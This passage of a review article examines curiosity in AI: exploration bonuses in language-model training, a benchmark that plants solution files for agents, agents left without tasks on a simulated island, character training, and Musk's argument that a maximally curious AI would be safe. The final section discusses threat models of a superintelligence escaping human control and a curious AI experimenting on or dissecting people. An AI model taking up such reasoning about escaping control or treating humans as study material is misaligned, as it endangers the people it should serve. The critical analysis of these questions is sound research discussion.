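| Wrong and likely | 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Wrong and unlikely | 0.75 | 0.29 | −0.71 |

Training with the bonus reinforces unlikely correct answers most and discourages confident wrong answers most. Dai and colleagues prove both effects for a simplified version of the training step. The bonus can't exceed a third, so a wrong answer never gets a higher reward than a correct one. But because of this cap, every answer whose typical token has a probability below about 0.72 gets the same maximum bonus, however unlikely it is.

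The other version uses the critic, a network that estimates how much reward a partly written answer will eventually earn. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads, each making its own estimate, and used the standard deviation of these estimates as the bonus. The estimates differ more on unfamiliar material, and their average spread fell steadily during training. In a simplified mathematical setting, the spread becomes proportional to a visit-count bonus as data accumulates, provided that each head trains on a different random part of the data. According to the proof, the spread should vanish if every head trains on all the data. Yet a critic with four heads trained that way did as well as one whose heads each trained on half, so the theory probably doesn't explain all of the benefit.

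They tested both versions by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table shows results for the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, and the average across four mathematics tests. PPO is the training method that uses a critic.

| Training | AIME: one answer correct | AIME: at least one of 16 correct | Average of four tests |
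|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.8% | 41.9% | 48.2% |
| GRPO with actor's bonus | 23.3% | 48.5% | 50.6% |
| PPO | 17.8% | 36.0% | 46.5% |
| PPO with 2 heads | 19.6% | 34.8% | 46.6% |
| PPO with 4 heads | 21.5% | 35.5% | 48.5% |
| PPO with 16 heads | 20.5% | 41.9% | 48.6% |

The actor's bonus raised the score for 16 tries more than the score for one, as would be expected if the model kept a wider range of solutions. The gains are modest, though, because AIME has only 30 questions a year, so 2.5 percentage points is less than one question.

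The bonus also failed in some versions. With two heads, it made almost no difference to the average. When the weight on the actor's bonus stayed constant, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. A steady linear decrease gave 48.7%. The best schedule kept the bonus high early on and then removed it abruptly. The Atari experiments of Chen and colleagues had also suggested that the right amount of curiosity changes during training.

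As a side effect, the actor's bonus kept the model's confidence useful as a sign of correctness. Early in ordinary training, the model gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, but this gap gradually disappeared. With the bonus, the gap remained. Although the bonus can be removed as a separate part of the design, removing it therefore changes accuracy, variety and confidence together.

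A related method, CoVo, adds a curiosity bonus to training that doesn't use correct answers. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) observed that when a model reasons correctly, its intermediate steps tend to point early and steadily to its final answer. CoVo cuts each solution into steps and checks which of several candidate answers the model assigns the highest probability after each one. It rewards solutions in which most steps favour the final answer and the model doesn't switch to another answer late. This comparison needs varied answers, which training tends to reduce, so the curiosity bonus rewards steps with low probabilities. A penalty prevents a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating the bonus. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a small Qwen model scored 68.2% when trained with CoVo and 67.4% when trained with GRPO using the correct answers.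 For a small Llama model, the scores were 51.2% and 51.8%. These scores are for the whole method, so they don't measure how much the curiosity bonus contributed.

### Varied answers or learning about the world?

Schmidhuber is among the critics of this use of "curiosity". *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that today's language-model agents "explore stochastically". CDE's perplexity bonus and CoVo's bonus both measure how unusual the model's own output is, but a model can produce more varied answers without learning anything about the world.

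Their example is an agent that investigates a new material. A random explorer thinks up many hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its notes. A curious one keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that would best tell them apart. It then uses the result to revise the hypotheses and choose the next experiment.

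Amayuelas and colleagues turn this into five requirements. The first four define curiosity about a subject someone else has chosen, and each can be tested without looking inside the agent.

| Requirement | What the agent must do | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the world will respond to its actions | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the task because of what it observes | Its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that didn't see the observations |
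| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for what they will teach it | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and stops doing so when the curiosity signal is removed |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the text it is reading has gone | Its accuracy survives a cleared context, but not the loss of its stored memory as well |
| Choose what to investigate | Find its own questions | None proposed |

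The fifth requirement applies only to open-ended curiosity, and systems that make discoveries within a problem set by people, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, don't meet it. Under these requirements, an agent that keeps a diary of its mistakes or a library of skills isn't yet curious, because nothing in it compares predictions with results and steers it towards better ones. When the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent.

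Amayuelas and colleagues consider the objection that language models already learn while they work. As a model reads more about a situation, its predictions about that situation improve, although its weights don't change. They accept that this in-context learning can meet the first two requirements, but reply that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve its predictions, and that it loses what it has learned when the text no longer fits in its context. They also consider the objection that agents with tools already interact with the world. They answer that interaction is necessary but not enough, since an agent can run a command and read the result without improving any prediction. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning changes the weights between tasks, which is too late to guide the next action. Meta-trained agents come closer because they adapt within a task.

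The criticism applies better to CDE's perplexity bonus than to its other bonus, which is based on disagreement among the critic's heads. The heads predict whether an outside program will accept an answer, so their disagreement concerns something beyond the model's own text, though only a checker's verdict. The requirement to retain improvements is also stricter than the ordinary meaning of curiosity. A person with amnesia can be curious about what is in a box, even if they forget it an hour later. But the behavioural tests are useful whatever the trait is called, especially the test of whether an agent acts in order to learn. This test separates an agent that seeks information from one that merely comes across it, which few experiments on language models have tried to do.

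### Systems that learn from their own experiments

Amayuelas and colleagues name WorldLLM as an example that meets the first four requirements. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, built it from three parts:

- A language model predicts what will happen after each action, using a list of hypotheses in its prompt.
- A second model proposes changes to the hypotheses, and the program generally keeps a change if it makes the observed events more probable.
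- A small neural network chooses actions in the game and receives a reward for collecting useful evidence.

Levy and colleagues tested it in a text game without a task reward. The player could water a seed to grow a plant, feed a plant to a small herbivore, or feed two plants to a large one. They compared a reward for prediction error with a reward for learning progress, which they measured as the absolute change in the logarithm of an event's predicted probability when the hypotheses changed. They also tried averaging progress over hand-defined groups of similar events. The table shows how much the hypotheses improved the predictions over the whole run. A score of 0 means no improvement over a model without hypotheses, and 1 means perfect prediction from the start.

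| What the player does | Random actions | Prediction error | Learning progress | Progress averaged by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to an object | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Picks up an object | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Grows a plant | 0.34 | 0.62 | −0.07 | 0.42 |
| Grows a small herbivore | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Grows a large herbivore | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

Prediction error beat learning progress on everything except moving around, which reverses the usual advice about noisy televisions. Learning progress on a single event is very noisy to measure, and the agent that pursued it spent most of its time walking from object to object. The game also suited prediction error unusually well because little in it was inherently unpredictable, and its more complex events had longer descriptions that were harder to predict. The agent's largest errors therefore came from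 the events most worth studying. Levy and colleagues don't expect this to hold in richer worlds.

The learned hypotheses were also less general than they looked. When the researchers changed the wording of the game's descriptions, the hypotheses no longer helped the model predict any of the growing events. Many of the hypotheses had simply quoted examples in the old wording.

AutoDiscovery, a 2026 system that Amayuelas and colleagues describe, uses a reward closer to information gain. Before and after an experiment on real data, a language model rates how likely a hypothesis is to be true. The size of the change in its rating guides the search for the next hypothesis. The system chooses which hypotheses to test, though people supply the data.

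In-context learning might offer a cheaper way to measure learning progress, since the model doesn't need retraining after each observation. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested this with sequence models built for the purpose, not general language models. They reward an observation according to how much it helps the model predict everything that follows:

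reward = Σ [log P(later observation | full history) − log P(later observation | history without this one)]

They prove that in most environments this reward measures something besides learning. Suppose the office robot already knows the whole building, but its wheels sometimes slip and take it through the wrong door. Seeing which room it has reached helps predict which room comes next. The robot is therefore rewarded for looking around, although it has nothing left to learn about the building. More generally, no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions can equal the true information gain in all such environments.

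The problem disappears when the result of an action doesn't depend on the agent's current situation, as in a series of separate laboratory tests. The reward then approaches the true information gain as the series gets longer. Elmoznino and colleagues trained agents in three settings of this kind: estimating an unknown function, breaking colour codes in the game Mastermind, and working out how potions change stones. In Mastermind and the potion task, an agent rewarded for surprise did well without noise but worse than random play with it. The agent with the new reward still learned effectively in the noisy versions. In the function task, it did as well as an agent trained directly on the test that measured success.

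In most jobs for language-model agents, unlike in a series of separate tests, earlier actions affect later ones. An agent that edits a file, for example, changes what its next command will do. Elmoznino and colleagues also note that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated, which would distort a reward calculated from their probabilities. So far, they have shown that a network with fixed weights can guide another agent's curiosity only in a restricted class of problems.

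### Practice without reward

Around 1930, experiments with rats challenged the idea that all learning depends on reward. Rats that had wandered through a maze without food improved abruptly once food appeared, so they must have learned the layout earlier. Edward Tolman called this latent learning. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models.

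In an unrewarded phase, a model answers questions and then trains on its own answers, with the same credit for each whether it is right or wrong. This raised six models' average scores on six mathematics tests by 2.4 to 12.9 percentage points. When the researchers then introduced rewards for correct answers, these models ended up 0.4 to 3.1 points ahead of models that had received rewards throughout. Results on computer-use tasks were similar for a small model but mixed for a larger one, which got worse on several tests during the unrewarded phase.

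The comparison with rats is loose, because a wandering rat receives new information about the maze, while a model that trains on its own answers to mathematics problems receives none from outside. The training mostly makes the model more likely to do what it already tended to do. This can help if its usual answers are better than its unusual ones, which is very close to what the paper's mathematical proof assumes. The largest gain, one Llama model's rise from 23% to 64% on school-level word problems, may partly reflect the model simply learning to present answers in a form the checker accepts.

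Xiong and colleagues' unrewarded phase reinforces a model's typical answers, while CDE's actor bonus favours unlikely ones. These effects are nearly opposite, yet each method raised mathematics scores by a few points. A higher test score is therefore poor evidence that a model has become more curious.

### Do agents follow up what they find?

A more direct test is to put something surprising and useful where an agent will come across it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in three benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (varied command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (bugs to fix in real software) and AppWorld (everyday chores in simulated apps). In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".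 The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A that the researchers had trained on terminal tasks.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used or opened it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

Both columns are shares of all runs. In the Terminal-Bench runs where an agent saw the file, gpt-oss-120b opened it about 46% of the time and the other two about 63%. The failure is much clearer in AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b saw the command in 97.5% of runs and called it in 0.5%.

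Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability "environmental curiosity", the tendency to notice and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. Opening the file takes one command and could save an hour's work, so even an ideal explorer that didn't seek knowledge for its own sake would open it. The test measures whether an agent recognises valuable information, and the agents often failed even at that.

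Several conditions changed how often they used the solution:

- **Tools.** Giving gpt-oss-120b a file editor as well as a command line cut its use of the solution on SWE-Bench from 17.4% to 11.3% of runs. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with an editor start editing instead of looking around.
- **Computation.** More reasoning before each action raised gpt-oss-120b's rate on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%, but left it near zero in AppWorld.
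- **Instructions.** Telling the agent to explore and to investigate every file it discovered raised the rate on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%.
- **Training data.** Command A used the solution in 3.7% of AppWorld runs after training on AppWorld tasks, and in 6.3% after training on a broader range of terminal tasks.

The training-data comparison also shows the narrowing described earlier. On the ordinary version of AppWorld, the narrowly trained model solved 44% of tasks on the first attempt, and the broadly trained model solved 35%. Over ten attempts, the broadly trained model was slightly ahead, at 64% to 62%. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of training agents to use unexpected information, including removing and restoring files mid-task. None raised the rate at which agents used it.

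They conclude that improving environmental curiosity also improves ordinary performance, but their results are mixed. Instructing gpt-oss-120b to investigate every file raised its score on the ordinary Terminal-Bench from 40.0% to 44.5%, but the file editor raised scores while reducing curiosity. GLM-4.7 had the best ordinary score in AppWorld, 63%, although it almost never called the solution command. An agent can evidently do well on familiar kinds of task without paying much attention to surprises.

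An agent might also leave a planted solution alone because using it would be cheating, in which case a low rate of use would be a sign of good behaviour. To check for deliberate avoidance, Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use. The agents never said they suspected a trap, and they said they preferred their own approach in at most 5% of cases. Usually they didn't mention the solution at all. Prompting gpt-oss-120b to reflect on its observations when it found the solution raised its rate of use from 37% to 53%.

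These checks don't rule out restraint. An agent's written reasoning can leave out things that influence its actions, and a prompt to reflect might give it permission as well as draw its attention. In 45% of the unused Terminal-Bench cases, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution, then carried on without using it or saying why. When the researchers named the file README.md, which gives no hint of an answer key, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as when it was named solution.sh. This is the best evidence against restraint, because an agent can't be avoiding an answer if it doesn't know the file contains one. Inattention is therefore the likelier explanation on Terminal-Bench. Restraint is harder to rule out in AppWorld, where it was clear what the command did. A note about an undocumented fault in one of the apps would make a cleaner test there, because an agent could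 use it without cheating.

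## Language-model agents left without a task

The agents that ignored planted solutions had been given a task, which may have limited their curiosity. Researchers have also run language-model agents without a task and recorded what they did.

### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put 13 agents on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. Every agent was the coding assistant Claude Code, running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 and renamed Eko. Each received a text listing of every object's position, size, shape and colour, and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw an object. The island had 12 cubes, a rock, a ring and flat-topped hills, the tallest called the Spire. There was no score or goal. The researchers also hid a rule for the agents to find, which was that new cubes appeared if the rock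 hit something with enough force.

Every hour, the program cleared the agent's conversation and reset the island. Only the agent's files survived: a diary of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs it had written. Each session began with the single word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

The agents did different things from this identical start. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built a column of at least 10 cubes. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at cubes arranged like pins. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart in the ring's memory. Agent 12 never climbed a hill and spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly, an hourglass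 and a sailboat. Agents sometimes did nothing. After finishing a model of a spiral galaxy, agent 9 answered repeated requests to continue, each with a single full stop.

### Signs of play

Unlike autotelic agents, Eko had no special component for choosing goals, so its goals came from the language model, its instructions and whatever it found on the island. Cloos and colleagues looked in its behaviour for four features that recur in theories of play:

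- **Self-made rules.** Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and set out to hop all the way round without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation.** In 25 consecutive sessions, agent 12 checked the list of pictures it had already made and built one that wasn't on it.
- **Make-believe.** Agent 10 arranged 12 cubes as a clock face. At 16:00 it went to stand at the four o'clock position as the hour hand.
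- **Goals held lightly.** Agents pursued goals that served no further purpose, and dropped or changed them along the way.

Agent 10's juggling record is the most detailed example of a goal with no outside value. The agent wrote a program to throw two cubes straight up and catch them in turn, and the program reported 50 perfect cycles. The agent then noticed that the 50 cycles together had taken only 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. It had mostly been grabbing each cube within a tenth of a second of releasing it. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, as a person who cared about playing fairly might. But developers also train coding assistants to check their results, and that training could explain the correction too.

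To compare models, the researchers ran 13 agents on each of two less capable models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 10 hours. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, judged the first 10 hours of every run. It read three transcripts at a time, one from each model, with the names removed. It picked out episodes and rated each from 0 to 100 on the four features, using examples of human play as a guide. For self-made rules, an agent scored 0 for moving a ball to a target in the obvious way and 50 for insisting that the ball bounce exactly three times before each attempt. Talk counted only if the agent also moved or handled something with a visible result.

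Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku on every feature, with Sonnet in between. Each agent's score is the sum of its episode scores, so an agent could score higher by doing more things or by doing them more playfully. The judge compared only Claude models, with no people on the same island, so the scores don't measure how close any of these agents came to human play.

### What the agents learned

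Cloos and colleagues then gave four one-hour tasks to the 13 experienced agents and to 13 new ones with blank notes. Both groups used the same language model weights, so any difference had to come from the notes.

| Task | New agents | After 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two five-cube towers | 15% (2 of 13) | 62% (8 of 13) |
| Most five-cube towers by one agent | 6 | 16 |
| Average number of objects put on the Spire | 3.5 | 10.3 |
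| Failed to throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground | More than half | 3 of 13 |
| Tallest single tower | Similar | Similar |

The island has 12 cubes, enough for only two five-cube towers, so an agent has to discover the rock trick to build a third. Almost all the experienced agents already had it in their notes. Building one tall tower may need only skills that a new agent can learn within the hour.

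These results show that experience on the island was useful, but they don't show that playfulness was the reason, because no comparison group spent 30 hours on assigned practice or a methodical survey. One new agent found the rock trick during the tower test itself. It had built two towers and recorded its goal as met, then kept looking around. After putting the rock down, it noticed an extra cube in the listing, investigated, and went on to build five towers. This agent had a task and still followed up the kind of surprise that Engländer and colleagues' agents usually ignored.

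To find out which notes mattered, the researchers deleted every mention of one belief from each of three experienced agents' files. They ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each task. With the rock trick deleted from its notes, agent 2 built two towers instead of six, and its other scores didn't change. That text was therefore responsible for a specific skill, but five repeats with one agent's notes can't show how often this would hold for other agents.

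Some of the agents' notes made them perform worse. Agent 7 had written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four cubes high, lower than any new agent's. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that a jump raised it by about two centimetres, and had advised itself not to waste time on climbing. It never got onto a hill in its 30 hours or in the tests, although other agents regularly jumped onto hills. A false note like this can last because an agent that trusts it is less likely to make the attempts that would disprove it.

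The third deletion removed a technique that the researchers hadn't known was possible. Even the hardest throw from the ground falls short of the top of the Spire, but six agents discovered that a cube thrown during a jump keeps some of the jump's speed. In agent 9's tests, a gentle upward throw reached 8.8 units from the ground and 25.6 on the way up in a jump, well above the Spire's 20. The agent reasoned that a throw on the way down should go lower than one from the ground, and that throw reached 8.1. The researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had added the rule while writing the island's code. When they deleted the technique from agent 1's notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other task, apparently because it went back to the slower but more reliable method of placing them.

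In its test, Agent 9 made a prediction, checked it and kept the result. This comes close to the learning world model that Amayuelas and colleagues say a curious agent needs. But the agents' science was uneven. One concluded that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, which can't be right because the island has no air.

### How much came from the instructions?

The agents had no task, but each had an instruction file called SOUL.md that read, "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." The file also described the agent as loving exploration and learning new things. The study's companion website, *Is this Machine Playing?*, describes the agent as having "a curious disposition and no goal". An agent with such a file might keep changing activities simply because a curious, easily bored character in a story would do so.

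Cloos and colleagues tested this by running five more agents without SOUL.md. They also cut their additions to the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent reads first, to little more than the locations of its files and the island. The agents took up a similar range of activities, so the file probably wasn't the main source of the variety. The researchers didn't report play scores or later test results for these five, so it's unclear whether they were equally playful.

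Two other influences remained. The agents still received an automatic message inviting them to do whatever they wanted, and the template for their notes included instructions to label untested ideas as hypotheses and write down what would confirm or refute them. Following these instructions is much like keeping a laboratory notebook, which may account for some of the experiments.

Describing the agents as curious wasn't enough on its own either. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the full instructions, including SOUL.md, but did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents reported laying out a pattern, and just one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. Each model ran in its own company's coding software, so the software may explain part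 of the difference.

The hourly resets also affected what the agents did. Without them, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. A reset gave agent 12 the same 12 cubes, an empty patch of ground and a list of its earlier pictures, so making another picture was an obvious next step. Eko chose its own activities, but it often tried to stop and the program made it continue, so it is harder to call those activities voluntary.

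Agent 10's enthusiasm is even harder to interpret. It greeted its first juggling success with "HOLY SHIT", but it had instructions in SOUL.md to use those words when a situation called for them. Cloos and colleagues describe their findings as an account of behaviour. They don't identify the mechanism behind it, and they leave open whether the agents experienced any fun.

### Other agents with nothing to do

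Agents in other settings have been less playful. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents only a memory store and a way to message a human operator. There were 18 runs, three for each of six models, and each run lasted 10 cycles. At the end of a cycle the agent wrote a note to itself, which it read at the start of the next. The runs fell into three patterns:

- **Projects (7 runs).** One agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a variation on a search algorithm inspired by ants. It wrote a simulation that it had no means of running, then found four bugs by thinking the program through.
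- **Experiments on itself (4 runs).** An agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It reread its description of itself instead, and designed a better test.
- **Philosophy about its own nature (7 runs).** One agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 compared its identity to a jazz improvisation.

All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider attributes this consistency to the models' training. The low randomness settings would also have made repeated runs more alike. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so the runs can't show whether it would have explored without being told to. The agent had no world to investigate, so it could explore only its existing knowledge, its own responses and the operator's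 responses.

Szeider also placed each model in each of the 18 histories and asked it to rate its own inner experience from 1 (none) to 10 (on a par with a human adult's). In the histories they had produced themselves, GPT-5's ratings averaged 1 and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 8.3. In Sonnet's histories, the models' average ratings ranged from 3.7 to 9.3. If the same record can lead to such different answers, a model's statement that it is enjoying itself is only weak evidence of enjoyment.

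Agents with ordinary computers mostly chose office work. In AI Village, a project of the organisation AI Digest, agents from several companies work on shared goals and message one another. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes a week in August 2025 when the agents could do as they liked. Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048, Claude Opus 4.1 attempted sudoku, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an eight-article newsletter about AI. But the agents spent most of the week documenting software faults that were probably their own mistakes. o3 spent days searching for a spreadsheet that the administrators said had never existed.

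The organisers later ruled out documents and bug reports for a free week in October, according to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer-generated art, and o3 struggled to build a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that in December, without that rule, some agents went back to cataloguing faults, in what one called an "Atlas of Friction". Others built dashboards or wrote philosophical letters to people. In February the organisers asked the agents not to sleep, wait or monitor. According to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026), the agents built an archive of the village's history, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays, mostly about how agents work together.

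Little of this resembles the invented games on the island. A game of 2048 comes closest, but the agents didn't invent its rules. The summaries are also unreliable, because a language model wrote them. In the August summary, Opus 4 gets a 512 tile in 2048 early in the week and its first 128 tile at the end, although a player has to make 128s to get a 512.

Smaller and older models often do almost nothing. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models the working files of imaginary public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing, and an open prompt like "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 97% of these runs but produced something or set themselves a task in only 19%. When asked to summarise the files, they produced something in 86% of runs, although they read the records in only half. Over all the runs, 84% of the agents' actions counted as exploring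 the files, but a third of those were rereadings, so frequent exploration doesn't show that an agent is learning much.

Inactivity doesn't prove that an agent lacks curiosity, either. In 32% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, compared with 1% when the same models had a nearly empty folder. Waiting for instructions may be sensible when an agent has access to a hospital's files, and the agents had no way to ask a question.

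Szeider's study and this one both tested Claude Sonnet 4, which behaved differently in the two settings. In Szeider's study, it had only a memory store and an operator to talk to, and it examined its own nature or ran experiments on itself. In this study, it had a folder of public records and the option to finish, and it typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped.

Agents without a task may also keep acting because they are continuing what they were already doing. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through agents' work in simulated households, science experiments and online shopping. Agents could still keep taking ordinary actions, and some did so after acknowledging that the task was missing. They could see their earlier actions, which may have suggested the next step. Eko likewise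 began each hour by reading about its earlier activities, so some of its persistence may have come from continuing a pattern.

### Curiosity as a trained trait

Taking SOUL.md away couldn't remove any curiosity that Anthropic had already trained into the model. *Claude's Character* (2024) explains that Anthropic first added "character training" to Claude 3, to develop traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Researchers write a list of traits. Claude generates messages that might bring out a trait, writes several replies that fit its character and ranks them by how well they fit. Anthropic uses the rankings to train a second model to score replies, then trains Claude to write replies that score well. Researchers closely check how each trait changes Claude's behaviour.

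The curiosity in this account is mainly an interest in other people's views and values, which differs from looking for new rooms or testing how far a cube will fly. The same training also left open whether an AI is sentient, instead of teaching Claude to deny it. If later models had similar training, this might help explain why Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all of Szeider's runs.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and values the company wants its models to have. Anthropic hopes that Claude will have "an intellectual curiosity that delights in learning and discussing ideas" and "a playful wit balanced with substance and depth", as separate traits of one character that also includes warmth, directness and honesty. It expects Claude to be more playful in casual conversation and more precise in technical discussion, while its character stays the same. Playfulness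 here is a manner of speaking, and the document's description of wit doesn't mention inventing rules or returning to a game.

A model that sounds curious doesn't necessarily explore. Anthropic began training its models for curiosity in 2024, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly stuck to one potion in Molinaro and colleagues' game.

Experiments can test whether one trait can change without affecting others. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models to adopt 11 characters, including humorous, poetic, loving and malicious ones. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. A larger model wrote replies in that character, and they trained the small model to favor these replies over its own. They then trained the small model on its descriptions of itself and on conversations between two copies of the character.

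To measure the result, the researchers offered the model two random traits from a list of about 150 single words and told it to adopt one without naming it. Another model then judged which trait the reply expressed. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to rank the traits with a method like the one used for chess players.

Training from a short character description changed many traits at once, evidently including some the description didn't mention. The loving character and another devoted to human flourishing both became less arrogant, but the second was more concerned with ethics and less inclined to flatter. The malicious character became more argumentative and less remorseful. The three models' trait rankings also became more alike, with the average correlation between them rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

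Part of this pattern comes from the chess-style ranking, in which some traits must fall when others rise. That doesn't explain why the traits that fell were so often the opposites of the ones the researchers wanted. Each character also combined several traits from the start. The humorous one, for example, called for gentle teasing, playful banter and jokes about its own mistakes, so its results don't isolate the effect of playfulness.

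Maiya and colleagues also found that character training withstood attempts to break the role better than a system prompt did, and better than activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. This fits the island result, in which removing the written description made no clear difference. But the training changed the models' manner more than the content of their replies. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of one model all declined to help, each in its own style. Similarly, a model trained to sound curious might ask more questions in conversation without exploring more when it has a body or a computer.

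Neither Anthropic's accounts nor these experiments separate curiosity from playfulness. None of the 11 characters was specifically curious, and nobody in these studies trained one trait while checking that the other stayed the same. A direct test would train one copy of a model to be curious and another to be playful, and leave both on the island with an untrained copy. If the curious copy ran more experiments without inventing more games, and the playful copy did the reverse, the two traits would have separable effects.

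## Arguments about whether a curious AI is safe

Anthropic trains curiosity into its models as one trait among several, while Elon Musk has proposed making it the most important one. In July 2023, Musk said his new company, xAI, aimed to build an AI whose purpose was to understand the universe. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) quotes his view that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would leave humanity alone because it would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity".

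### The case for a curious AI

Musk has since added to the list. Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025) quotes Musk naming "truth and beauty and curiosity". The fullest recent version comes from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, the year in which Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI. Together with Musk's remarks from 2023, it gives an argument in four steps:

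1. People won't be able to control an AI that is vastly more intelligent than they are, so the future depends on what the AI values.
2. Programming morality into it means choosing whose morality, and the rules might go wrong.
3. An AI that wants to understand the universe will also want to see what becomes of humanity.
4. Destroying humanity would lose that information in return for a tiny increase in the number of robots or solar panels.

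The last step of the argument is stronger than the slogan that people are more interesting than rocks. Humanity only has to be worth more to the AI than the small amount of material the AI would gain by destroying it, even if humanity isn't the most interesting thing in the universe. Destruction is also permanent, so an AI that isn't sure what it will want to study later has a reason to wait.

Musk told Patel that these were "only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. He also reportedly told staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) asks why it would matter who came first. Musk's argument explains why, since he thinks the builder can still influence the AI's values even if nobody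 can control it afterwards.

### Interest in people is not care for them

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the original proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable for comparison.

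Patel similarly objected that people want to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk answered that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees. When Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell it to. That answer relies on a second value, loyalty to people, which curiosity alone doesn't supply.

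A curious AI might also find something else more interesting than people. Musk told Patel that robots would be a poor replacement for humans because they would be identical copies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replies that an AI that cared about variety could make its robots different from one another. An AI that maximises interest would compare humanity with everything it could build from the same resources, not only with the rocks on Mars. Musk's point about resources is a partial answer, since the AI could fill other star systems with robots and still spare the Earth.

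This is a weaker answer to the worry about experiments. Alexander recalls that scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to studies such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Leaving human society intact may also be an inefficient way to study it, since an AI might learn more by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest. Soares makes the same point about efficiency in a footnote to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*.

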